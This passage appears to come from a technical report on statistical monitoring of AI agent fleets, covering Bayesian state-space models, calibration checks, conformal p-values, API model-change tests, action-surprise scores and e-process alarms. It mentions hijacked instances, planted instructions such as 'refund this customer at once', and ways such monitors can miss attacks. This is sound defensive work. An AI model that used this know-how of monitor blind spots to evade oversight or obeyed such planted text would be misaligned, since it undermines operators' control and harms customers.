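Each hour provides weaker evidence than the one before because the baseline is adapting. The cumulative factor still crosses the 0.1 threshold in the fourth hour, whereas a monitor that evaluated each hour separately would never have reached it.

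Chen, Irie and colleagues also suggest a limit on the run length, such as four hours, to catch gradual drift. This limit can trigger on very little evidence. In the retry example, hourly counts of 0, 1, 1 and 1 would reach the limit with a cumulative factor of 0.94, which barely favours the alternative. An operator can reasonably let such a signal loosen the baseline without sending it to a reviewer.

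### Rejecting an outlier or adapting to a change

When a count does not fit the forecast, that count alone is not enough to tell whether it was a one-off event or the instance's normal rate has changed. The monitor should leave a one-off event out of the baseline, but update the baseline quickly if the rate has changed.

The procedure from Chen, Irie and colleagues postpones the decision. Suppose the instance makes nine retries, giving a Bayes factor below 0.1. The monitor leaves this count out of its estimate, which stays at Gamma(18, 9), and applies the small discount factor before the next hour to get Gamma(1.8, 0.9). The mean is still two, but with so little evidence left, the next count will largely determine the estimate. The estimate stays at two if the instance returns to two retries, but rises to 5.7 if it makes another nine.

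When the cumulative factor crosses the threshold or the run is too long, several hours of evidence point to a change, so the monitor applies the small discount factor and keeps the latest count. After the four hours with seven retries, this raises the estimated rate to 5.2, whereas the routine update would have raised it only to 3.7. The monitor then starts a new run.

Chen, Irie and colleagues counted visitors moving between sections of the Fox News website in half-minute intervals, and monitored each pair of sections separately. On the morning of 23 February 2015, traffic from the homepage to world news surged after about 23 minutes, and the monitor intervened three times to adapt. It intervened again at about 32 and 48 minutes because of long runs that suggested gradual drift. Traffic from the homepage to the science section was steadier and prompted only two interventions. These examples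 show that the monitor can work, but they do not measure how often it misses a change or raises a false alarm. Chen, Irie and colleagues add that in practice, people should do much more at each intervention than the automatic rule does.

That advice applies even more strongly to a fleet. West and Harrison's method protects forecast quality, and a forecaster can discard an outlier. In the marketplace, an outlier may be the hour when someone hijacked the instance, so excluding a count from the baseline should never remove it from the review queue. Similarly, adapting to a higher rate improves the next forecast but does not make that rate acceptable.

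One safeguard is a fixed tolerance. The marketplace might decide that an underlying rate above four retries an hour needs investigation, whatever the instance's history, and use the model to calculate the probability that the rate is above four. After a single count of seven, the probability is about 0.5%. After four such counts and the adaptation, it is about 75%, and after 24 of them under the routine updates, it is above 99.9%. This probability grows even as the baseline moves and the forecast errors shrink. A fixed tolerance also prevents needless reviews of trivial changes, which a long history can make statistically clear, but someone has to choose the limit.

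### From machines to AI systems

Most evidence for these methods comes from outside AI. *BSSAD* (Anjum, Lin and Zhan, 2023), for example, uses data from groups of sensors. A state-space model needs equations for how the state changes and how it produces the measurements, and for many systems nobody can derive these from physics. BSSAD uses neural networks to learn these relationships from data. It then tracks the state with either an ensemble Kalman filter or a particle filter, both of which use many simulated guesses instead of exact formulas. A particle filter moves each guess forward, gives more weight to those that fit the new measurement, and replaces poor guesses with copies of better ones. BSSAD flags a measurement that lies too far from the predicted distribution.

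Anjum and colleagues report an F1 score above 0.95 on five datasets. That is a strong result for sensor data, but, as with the trace detectors, a high F1 score does not mean the false-alarm rate is low enough for a fleet. A language-model agent also has no fixed set of sensors, and a new tool or prompt can change what its scores mean.

A more recent Bayesian monitor avoids the contaminated baseline by learning only from healthy data. In *Explainable Condition Monitoring via Probabilistic Anomaly Detection Applied to Helicopter Transmissions*, Raffa Ugolini, Leoni and colleagues (2026) applied it to a public machine-maintenance benchmark and several years of helicopter data. The model predicts the distribution of one health indicator from the other measurements taken at the same time. The monitor then calculates where each new value falls in that distribution and combines recent values, giving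 the latest the most weight. They report detection performance competitive with leading methods.

Unlike a state-space model, this monitor has no level that moves from hour to hour, and it assumes that successive readings are independent once the other measurements are known. An anomaly therefore cannot shift the baseline while the monitor is running. But the monitor also assumes that healthy behaviour keeps the same statistical pattern, apart from changes that the other measurements explain. That is more plausible for a gearbox than for an AI instance that receives a new model version every few weeks. Like Dubey's sequence monitor, it would need refitting after the AI model changes, and the operator would need some way of knowing that the new data reflected healthy behaviour.

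Work aimed at AI systems themselves is mostly theoretical. In *CENTRY* (2026), Banerjee and Raju describe a proposal by Dixon for assessing the risks of AI agents, particularly in managing investment portfolios. Dixon represents the agent as a partially observed Markov decision process, a model of acting when the true state of the world is hidden. The hidden state is a regime, the general conditions the agent is working under. A language model serves as an approximate Bayesian filter, estimating the probability of each regime. Dixon derives measures of the risk of extreme losses from those probabilities. A companion paper separates the possible sources of error, including the filter, the forecast and the agent's policy, so that each can be independently validated.

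For the marketplace, the regimes might be "ordinary service", "faulty tool" and "hostile instructions". A language model can use evidence that is missing from the counts, such as a customer message telling the instance to ignore its rules. But it can also state probabilities without following Bayes' rule. It might count the same clue twice, or fail to account for how rare hostile instructions are. An operator could first test it on problems with known answers. For example, given the retry history and a count of seven, its estimate should be close to 2.5.

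Banerjee and Raju's own system, CENTRY, extends the state-space idea to the causes of risk. It has a fast-changing hidden state for the AI system's interactions with its environment and three slow-changing states for risks from its data, hardware and models. CENTRY repeatedly predicts what will happen, compares the prediction with what happened, infers which hidden risks could explain the difference, and updates its parameters. It can then restrict the component that appears responsible, for instance by changing which model the AI system uses.

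Banerjee and Raju derive guarantees about detection delay and false alarms, each under stated assumptions. They acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which component caused a problem, and they call the division into three components a deliberately restricted first approximation. This division leaves out prompts, external tools, human oversight and interactions between AI systems unless an operator adds them. Those omissions matter for a fleet because two of the marketplace's faults, the hijacked instance and the mistranslated prompt, began outside the three components.

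Neither proposal comes with evidence from deployed AI systems. Banerjee and Raju list a model and formal results as their contributions and announce an illustrative example, but they claim no field test. In describing Dixon's work, they mention no test on a deployed system either. An operator could reasonably borrow ideas from both proposals, but would have no measured detection or false-alarm rates to rely on. The closest precedent may be *Bayes Watch* (Murph, Storlie and colleagues, 2023), which describes a monitor designed with predictive models in production in mind. The monitor uses change-point detection, which looks for when a process switched from one pattern to another.

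### Wrong models and thin data

Every probability in the retry example depends on the model being roughly right. A common mistake is to leave out a regular pattern. If refusals become harder to resolve every morning when a supplier's system restarts, the retry rate will jump at the same time each day. The local-level model forecasts no change from hour to hour, so it will produce a large forecast error every morning and then adapt just as the rate returns to normal.

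Chen, Banks and West met a related problem. An earlier, simpler version of their traffic model could not adequately follow trends or abrupt changes, so they replaced it with one that tracks both a level and a slope. Their general form, for the logarithm of a rate, is:

λₜ = Fₜ′θₜ

θₜ = Gₜθₜ₋₁ + ωₜ

The state θₜ is now a list of numbers, such as a level, a slope and the effect of the time of day. Fₜ sets how much each one contributes to the current hour's rate, Gₜ sets how they carry forward to the next hour, and ωₜ is random movement. With F and G set to 1, the model reduces to the single drifting level. The marketplace could include the hour, the model version and the type of customer in Fₜ. Each addition removes some false alarms but can hide a fault. For example, a monitor that adjusts for model version will no longer flag a version that makes every instance retry more.

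A model can also have the right average and the wrong spread. The Poisson distribution assumes that retries occur independently, but an agent that fails once may try again several times in quick succession. Suppose retries always come in bursts of three but still average two an hour. Seven or more then occur in about 3% of hours, four times as often as the model forecasts, so the monitor would raise four times as many false alarms as planned, even with a perfect estimate of the average. Chen, Irie and colleagues note that some of their traffic data may need an extra term for variation beyond the Poisson. A calibration check, which compares forecasts with outcomes over many hours, can expose such errors.

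Sparse data cause a different problem. Suppose an instance with the Gamma(20, 10) history keeps receiving refusals but does not retry for three days. Repeated discounting shrinks the first parameter almost to zero, while the second stays at ten. The model now gives a single retry a probability of about 0.1%, making it more surprising than seven retries were at the start, so one harmless retry could set off an alarm.

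Chen, Irie and colleagues had the same difficulty with pairs of web pages that few visitors moved between. They made the discount factor depend on the amount of evidence:

δₜ = d + (1 − d) exp(−k rₜ₋₁)

Here d is the usual discount factor, rₜ₋₁ is the first parameter of the gamma distribution and k is a positive constant. When rₜ₋₁ is large, the exponential term nearly vanishes and the model discounts by d as before. When rₜ₋₁ is close to zero, the factor approaches 1 and discounting almost stops. The length of the counting interval also matters. They chose half a minute as a compromise, although it still produced volatile estimates for some of the quietest pairs.

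A new instance has no history, so its first forecasts depend entirely on the starting distribution. Basing that distribution on the rest of the fleet would make a fault present from the first hour stand out, whereas a vague distribution would let the fault become part of the baseline.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Each retry forecast needs only two stored numbers per instance and a few lines of arithmetic, and the monitors can run in parallel. Chen, Banks and West applied their richer model to more than 56,000 pairs of page categories, several times the number of instances in the marketplace. Tracking many scores per instance takes more elaborate methods because the scores tend to be correlated. *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix–variate Models* (Billio, Casarin and colleagues, 2025) extends sequential Bayes factors to whole tables of measurements. For a fleet, such a table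 could have a row for each instance and a column for each score.

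## Forecasting whole distributions and checking their calibration

A monitor that tracks only the average score can miss a change in how scores vary around it. Suppose two marketplaces run fleets of the same size, each averaging 10 tool calls per session. In fleet A, calls per session follow a Poisson distribution. In fleet B, 95% of sessions average 8 calls, but the other 5% get stuck repeating searches and average 48, with Poisson variation around each average.

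| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 10 | 8 |
| Sessions with more than 15 calls | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Sessions with more than 18 calls | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| 99th percentile | 18 | 54 |

At 500,000 sessions an hour, the hourly averages for fleets A and B both stay within a few hundredths of 10, even though fleet B has about 25,000 very long sessions an hour and fleet A has almost none. To detect this difference, a monitor has to forecast the whole distribution. State-space models already do this, but an operator still needs to check that the forecast's spread and tails are right.

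### Quantiles and the probability integral transform

Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the score will be x or lower. A quantile forecast gives the value that the score should stay at or below with probability τ:

q(τ) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ τ

For fleet A, the 95th percentile is 15 calls and the 99th is 18. The choice of quantile matters because, if fleet A began to behave like fleet B, the share of sessions above 15 calls would barely change, but the share above 18 would rise sevenfold.

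*Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) notes that a forecast reduced to a single value, such as a quantile, needs a matching scoring function. Quantile forecasts are usually scored with the pinball loss. For a quantile at level τ, it adds τ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1 − τ for each unit by which it falls short. For a 95th percentile forecast, a session with 10 more calls than forecast has a loss of 9.5, and one with 10 fewer has a loss of 0.5. The average loss is lowest when about 5% of sessions exceed the forecast.

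The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks all the quantiles together. It replaces each observation y with its position in the forecast distribution:

u = F(y)

If the forecast is right and the score is continuous, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Counts need a small adjustment because many sessions have the same value:

u = F(y − 1) + V × P(y)

P(y) is the forecast probability of exactly y calls, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. Under fleet A's forecast, a session with 15 calls gets a value between 0.917 and 0.951.

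Weather forecasters plot these values in a histogram, as *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) describes. A flat histogram suggests good calibration, meaning that events occur about as often as forecast. A U shape means the forecast is too narrow, and a hump means it is too wide. If an operator applied fleet A's forecast to fleet B, about 70% of the values would be below 0.5 and about 5% would be above 0.99.

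### Checking 1,000 forecasts

Suppose a monitor forecasts the 95th percentile for each of 1,000 independent observations. About 50 should exceed their forecasts, but 90 do. The standard error of the count is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9, so the excess is:

(90 − 50) / 6.9 ≈ 5.8 standard errors

Chance would almost never produce such an excess, so the forecast's upper tail is too thin.

That conclusion depends on independence. Suppose the 1,000 observations are 50 sessions from each of 20 instances. A slow supplier system may lengthen many of one instance's sessions at once. The expected count is still 50, but the exceedances arrive in clusters and the count varies more. With m sessions per instance and a correlation of ρ between exceedances in the same instance, the standard error grows by a factor of:

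√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard error to about 16.7, so 90 exceedances are only 2.4 standard errors above the expected number. At a correlation of 0.2, they are 1.8 standard errors above it, which is weak evidence of a bad forecast. The operator can estimate this effect by comparing exceedance rates between instances. But if one outage slows every instance, the instances are not independent either, and the operator should compare separate days instead.

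A forecast can also pass this check but be of little use. Suppose 10% of observations exceed the forecast in the morning and none do in the afternoon. The overall rate is 5%, but the monitor raises too many morning alarms and misses afternoon faults. A forecast based on the whole fleet's sessions can be calibrated for the fleet but far too wide for an instance that handles only delivery questions. Forecasters therefore try to make distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated, a principle that *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) calls widely accepted.

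### Scores for comparing forecasts

Two scores measure calibration and narrowness together. Lower is better for both. The log score is:

LogS = −log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability, or the density for a continuous score, that the forecast gave to the observed value. The penalty is large when the forecast treated the outcome as improbable. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

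The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when the threshold x is at or above the observed value y, and 0 otherwise. For every possible threshold, the CRPS takes the difference between this term and the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, squares it, and adds up the results. The score is in the same unit as the outcome, here tool calls. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

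Both scores are strictly proper, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. The squared error of the mean lacks this property because it gives the same result for fleet A's forecast and fleet B's, which both have a mean of 10.

The log score and the CRPS can still lead to different conclusions about imperfect forecasts. A session with 48 calls gets a log score of about 40 under fleet A's forecast and 5.9 under fleet B's, using natural logarithms. The CRPS is about 36 calls for fleet A and 35 for fleet B, so it barely reflects the much higher probability that fleet B's forecast gave to such sessions.

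Du (2020) objects in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the CRPS gives better scores to outcomes near the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave them little probability. Suppose a fleet handles quick lookups that take 2 calls and disputes that take 18. The forecast gives each 49% and leaves 2% for a session with 10 calls. Lower scores are better, and the 10-call session gets a CRPS of 3.84, compared with 4.00 for a routine lookup. The log score reverses the ranking, with 3.9 for the 10-call session and 0.7 for the lookup.

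Du recommends always including the log score when evaluating forecasts. That advice suits anomaly detection, where improbable outcomes matter most. But if a forecast gives an outcome zero probability and that outcome occurs even once, the average log score becomes infinite, so a monitor should assign every possible value a nonzero probability.

### Conformal p-values

Many detectors produce a number with no probability attached. Dubey's sequence monitor, for instance, accumulates prediction errors, and an operator cannot tell from the total alone how often a normal session would score as high. Conformal methods answer this by ranking the new score among scores from sessions known to be normal. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard formula:

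p = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The n normal sessions form a calibration set, which the operator keeps separate from the detector's training data. Suppose the marketplace has 999 such sessions and four score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is then 5/1,000, or 0.005. An operator who flags every session with a p-value of 0.01 or less has at most a 1% chance of flagging a normal session.

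The guarantee holds regardless of the detector's quality, so a useless detector would keep the guaranteed false-alarm rate but catch almost nothing. Flagging anything at a low false-alarm rate requires enough calibration data, because with n calibration sessions the p-value can never fall below 1/(n + 1). With 99 sessions, the minimum is 1%, so the marketplace could not flag anything at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

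The p-values also depend on one another. If the 999 sessions happen to include few long ones, every long session that day gets a p-value that is too low. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe such p-values as individually valid but mutually dependent. This dependence complicates any decision based on many p-values, including decisions that use the conformal martingales that accumulate them over time.

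The method requires the calibration sessions and the new session to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Deployment breaks this condition because earlier replies and tool results influence later prompts. Xie adds that document sources change and that model updates may shift the answers. For example, if a customer posts online the wording that got her a refund and others copy it the next day, later sessions differ from earlier ones because of how an instance replied to her. If the share of harmless sessions above the threshold rises from 1% to 6%, the marketplace gets about 30,000 false alarms an hour instead of 5,000.

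Dependence within a session is easier to handle. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* sets a conformal threshold for individual steps, using successful runs that its detector did not train on. But each step in a run depends on the previous ones, so steps are hard to treat as exchangeable. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) instead combines the step scores into one score for the whole run. Its basic guarantee, which limits the rate of accepted runs that contain a failure, requires exchangeability only between complete runs.

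For changing conditions, Opoku and Banahene give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one. They then compute an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

Each wᵢ is the weight of one calibration run. If the marketplace has 1,000 runs but only 20 resemble current traffic and share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 20. Opoku and Banahene warn that a threshold based on so little data is fragile.

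### Testing whether the model has changed

An operator can separate changes in the model from changes in its customers by sending the same prompts each time and comparing the answers with a reference sample, such as last month's answers. This two-sample test suits companies that rent a model through an API (a connection to a provider's servers) and cannot inspect the weights.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the question of whether an API serves the expected model as a test of this kind. They measure how much answers resemble one another within each sample and between the two:

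MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Here p and p′ are reference answers to a prompt, q and q′ are the API's answers to it, and E denotes an average. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of one) or character. If both sources have the same distribution, answers from different sources are, on average, as similar as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero. To allow for chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels "reference" and "API" many times and count how often the shuffled data give an MMD at least as large as the original.

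The test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4% in simulations with 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The altered models included quantised ones, whose weights a provider has rounded to save computing power. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one provider's version of a Llama model. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. A flagged model has not necessarily become worse. On a coding task, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between providers.

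*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported that, for smaller quantised models, the test's detection probability stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results. Because these detection rates conflict with the earlier simulations, an operator should measure detection on its own model before relying on the test.

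*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the PIT to language models. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the API and many from a trusted local copy. The auditor scores each answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then finds the API answer's position among the local ones. If the models are identical, these positions are uniformly distributed. The test detected substitutions more often than the MMD test with the same number of API queries. It uses ordinary questions, so a dishonest provider cannot easily recognise an audit. But it needs a local copy, so it cannot audit models whose weights are secret. *DiFR* (2025) observes that both tests check consistency with a distribution. They cannot establish which model produced a particular answer.

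In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a test cheap enough for continuous monitoring. They send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test, and they monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. Their method could detect a change as small as one step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

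Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model from its replies alone. They look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, an unchanged model gives sometimes one token, sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the weights can make it give the same one every time. They report accuracy close to that of methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest test that uses only replies. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, caught all 155 substitutions in its test and wrongly rejected none of 16 unchanged models.

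An agent's choice of tool may be a better signal than the wording of its answers. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendars, and compare how often it picks each one. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. They also ran 15 tests on five unchanged models, using three different system prompts (the provider's standing instructions). Their method wrongly reported a different model once, the MMD test 10 times and Zhu and colleagues' test eight times. Even a system prompt with a single space caused this error in the MMD test for three of the five models. All five had fewer than two billion parameters, so these error rates may not hold for larger models.

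Whether such a result is a false alarm depends on what the test is meant to detect. An auditor checking whether the weights are the same should ignore a new system prompt, but a fleet operator may want to hear about it because the prompt can change what customers receive.

Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. Wang and colleagues' test detected the replacement of GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini when it affected 60% of requests, but not when it affected 50%. Real faults can affect a smaller share. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

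### Surprise at an agent's next action

A test with fixed prompts cannot find an instance that a customer has hijacked, because the model itself is unchanged. For that, the monitor has to examine what the instance does in its own session. A reference model can read the session so far and assign a probability to each possible next action. The surprise of the action a that the instance takes is:

surprise = −log₂ π(a | h)

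Here h is the history and π is the reference model's probability. This is the same log score, measured in bits. One bit corresponds to a probability of one half, and each further bit halves the probability.

Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp. The reference model assigns a probability of 80% to looking up the order, 15% to asking for a photograph, 4% to an immediate refund and 1% to changing the email address on the account. The corresponding surprises are 0.3, 2.7, 4.6 and 6.6 bits.

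*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) shows how to obtain such probabilities for an agent that can call one of 16 tools or reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. One of those tokens starts a tool call, and its probability is split among the 16 tools according to how likely each tool's name is to follow. If the agent's provider does not reveal these probabilities, the operator would need a separate model as the reference.

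Security researchers apply the same idea to system logs. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) trains a language model on normal logs and computes the perplexity of each new entry:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log q(xₜ | earlier tokens, context))

T is the number of tokens in the entry and q is the model's probability for each one. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Averaging over the entry keeps long entries from looking suspicious just because of their length. The method assumes that attacks leave logs with unusual vocabulary, syntax or order, so an attacker who uses ordinary commands in an ordinary order could go undetected.

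How surprising an action appears also depends on the history given to the reference model. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI* describes failures that look normal until the reference model is given the user's statements and earlier tool results. But more context can also hide a hijacking. If a tool result contains the planted instruction "refund this customer at once", a reference model with this text in its context may raise the probability of a refund from 4% to 70%, which lowers the surprise from 4.6 bits to 0.5. An operator could compute surprise with and without untrusted text and examine actions where the two values differ greatly.

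Nor does a fixed number of bits have the same meaning everywhere. If an instance can recommend any of 1,000 equally suitable lamps, every recommendation has a surprise of 10 bits. The monitor should therefore compare the surprise with its expected value, the entropy:

H = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a)

For the broken lamp, the entropy is 0.9 bits, so a surprise of 6.6 bits stands out. For the recommendation, the entropy is 10 bits, so a surprise of 10 bits is what the operator should expect.

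### Rare actions and harmful actions

Even a calibrated surprise score measures how unusual an action is, not how harmful it is. Suppose an instance arranges a delivery to Greenland, an action with a probability of one in 5,000. The surprise is 12.3 bits, although the delivery is harmless. Another instance exposes a customer's home address by copying it into a note that every seller can read. If the fleet does this in 90% of similar cases, the surprise is only 0.15 bits.

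A large fleet produces many rare but harmless actions. At 10 tool calls per session, the marketplace's instances make five million calls an hour, so a call with a probability of one in 100,000 occurs about 50 times an hour. A better forecast does not help detect common harmful actions, because it makes them even less surprising.

The missing quantity is the consequence of the action. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by the loss it would cause:

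R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is an outcome, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is the loss. Surprise doesn't account for loss, so the operator has to specify it. The marketplace could require review of every change to a seller's bank account, even one with a surprise of only 0.1 bits, and ignore a search of its public catalogue with a surprise of 12 bits.

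## Controlling false alarms when monitoring never stops

A test can be reliable when an operator runs it once and unreliable when the operator keeps repeating it. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the marketplace runs it 100 times on independent data while nothing is wrong. The chance of getting through without a false alarm is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the chance of at least one is 99.4%. A stricter threshold only postpones the problem. The threshold of eight refunds gives each ordinary instance a false alarm about once in 1,300 hours, which is six or seven times a year. (Testing 10,000 instances at once multiplies the false alarms again and needs its own correction.)

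### Shewhart limits and the cusum

Factories faced the same problem. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, plotted measurements on a chart with limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the mean, and staff investigated any point outside them. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, one point in 370 falls outside by chance, on average. The chart's average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm, is therefore 370. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) lists the average run length and the average detection delay as measures of a change detector's performance.

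A Shewhart chart evaluates each point separately, so it is slow to detect small changes. The cusum, which E. S. Page published in 1954, accumulates them:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the standardised score and k is an allowance, often 0.5. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h, often 5. Ordinary scores average zero, so subtracting the allowance tends to bring the sum back down. If scores rise by one standard deviation, each adds about 0.5 on average, and the sum reaches 5 after about ten observations. A second cusum detects falls.

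| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart: average observations to an alarm | Pair of cusums: average observations to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cusum detects small changes about four times sooner than the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms, but the Shewhart chart is slightly quicker to detect large changes. An operator who wants faster alarms can lower the cusum's threshold, h, from 5 to 4. This reduces the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 8.4, but it also reduces the average run length between false alarms from 465 observations to 168.

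A monitor with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. With an average of 465, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 observations is about one in five. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a monitor sounds an alarm at once in 99% of deployments but has an average run length of about 10,000 because it waits a million observations in the other 1%. An operator can instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but this often means slower detection (*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, 2026).

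### E-processes and Ville's inequality

The figures in the table also assume independent, normally distributed scores with a known mean and spread, which agents seldom produce. An e-process, a running measure of evidence that an operator can check at any time, assumes less. The usual explanation compares it to a gambler's money.

Suppose the marketplace permits at most 10% of its refunds to be wrong, and people review a random sample. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate is above the limit. After each review, the gambler's money is multiplied by a factor that Cao uses:

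Gₜ = 1 + λ(Lₜ − τ)

Lₜ is 1 if the refund was wrong and 0 if it was right, τ is the permitted rate of 0.10, and λ is the size of the bet. The gambler must choose λ before seeing the result. A λ of 10/9 suits a suspected failure rate of 20%. With that bet, a wrong refund doubles the gambler's money and a correct one multiplies it by 8/9.

If the true failure rate is 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, the gambler loses on average. The gambler's money, Mₜ, is therefore an e-process: it starts at 1, never becomes negative and, as long as the failure rate is at most 10%, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever someone decides to stop.

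A large fortune is then unlikely unless the limit has been broken. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, makes this exact:

P(Mₜ ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $c. The expected final amount is still at most $1. The gambler ends with at least $c if the money reaches that level and at least $0 otherwise, so the expected final amount is at least c × P(reaching c). That product therefore cannot exceed 1. Setting c = 1/α gives the alarm rule. To keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, the marketplace waits to raise an alarm until the evidence reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

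If every fifth refund is wrong, the gambler has $2.43 after 20 reviews, $5.91 after 40 and $14.36 after 60. The total passes $20 at the 70th review. The marketplace could check the total after every review without weakening the guarantee.

The guarantee requires only that each reviewed refund has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, given everything that came before, so reviews do not have to be independent. Random sampling matters more, because if reviewers pick the most suspicious refunds, more than 10% of their sample may be wrong even though the fleet is within its limit.

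As with conformal p-values, limiting false alarms does not guarantee detection. If the true failure rate is 12%, the bet designed for 20% shrinks the money by about 2% per review, so the alarm may never sound even though the fleet is over its limit. With this bet, the money grows over time only when the failure rate is above about 14.5%. The gambler can avoid relying on one guess by dividing the dollar among several bets, each suited to a different rate. *E-detectors* (2022), which develops change detection along these lines, shows that combining bets this way preserves the false-alarm guarantee.

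### Restarting the bet

A long healthy period can also delay detection. Suppose 5% of refunds are wrong for the first 1,000 reviews, and then the rate jumps to 20%. By then the gambler has lost almost everything and would need about 1,800 more reviews to reach $20, compared with about 70 from a fresh start.

One solution is to top the gambler up to $1 whenever the money falls below that amount:

Uₜ = Gₜ × max(1, Uₜ₋₁)

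This rule is a CUSUM in another form, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition and the floor of 1 into a floor of 0. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds $1 before every bet.

Ville's inequality no longer applies with the free money, but the top-ups add at most $1 per review, so the expected total grows by at most $1 per review while the limit holds. Cao proves that if the alarm sounds at $A, the average run length is then at least A reviews, and the probability of a false alarm within the first m reviews is at most m/A. A threshold of $20 would guarantee an average of only 20 reviews, so the marketplace needs a much higher threshold. At $10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 500 reviews is at most 5%. A rise in the failure rate to 20% then triggers an alarm within 223 reviews on average, however long the healthy period before it.

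The same method can detect a change faster than the threshold of eight refunds an hour. An instance whose refund rate doubled from 4% to 8% took nearly a day to cross that threshold. If the marketplace instead updates a bet after every conversation and sets A at 65,000 conversations, or 1,300 hours, to match the earlier rate of false alarms, the average delay is at most about 14.5 hours by Cao's formula.

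### Telling judge drift from system drift

When the marketplace uses a language-model judge to rate conversations, a fall in the ratings could mean that the instances have become worse or that the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a way to separate the two. Before monitoring starts, people rate a fixed set of old items, called anchors. The current judge keeps re-rating them, and an e-process tracks the gap between its ratings and the human ones. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can move that gap. A second e-process tracks the ratings of new items.

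Li tested the method on two public datasets, one of assistant replies (HelpSteer2) and one of summaries (TL;DR). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change began at item 300. The judge re-rated one of 200 anchors after every five items. Li ran each condition 60 times and compared the e-process with two older methods on the same anchor ratings. The first, a rolling z-test, compares recent ratings with the baseline at the 5% level whenever a new rating arrives. Li describes it as standard industry practice. The second, Page–Hinkley, is a relative of the cusum, and Li set its threshold using 60 extra streams without drift. To simulate judge drift, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher ratings. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for replies and the second is for summaries.

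| Monitor | False alarms on streams without drift | Judge change detected | Median delay, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 555 / 550 |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 498 / 555 |

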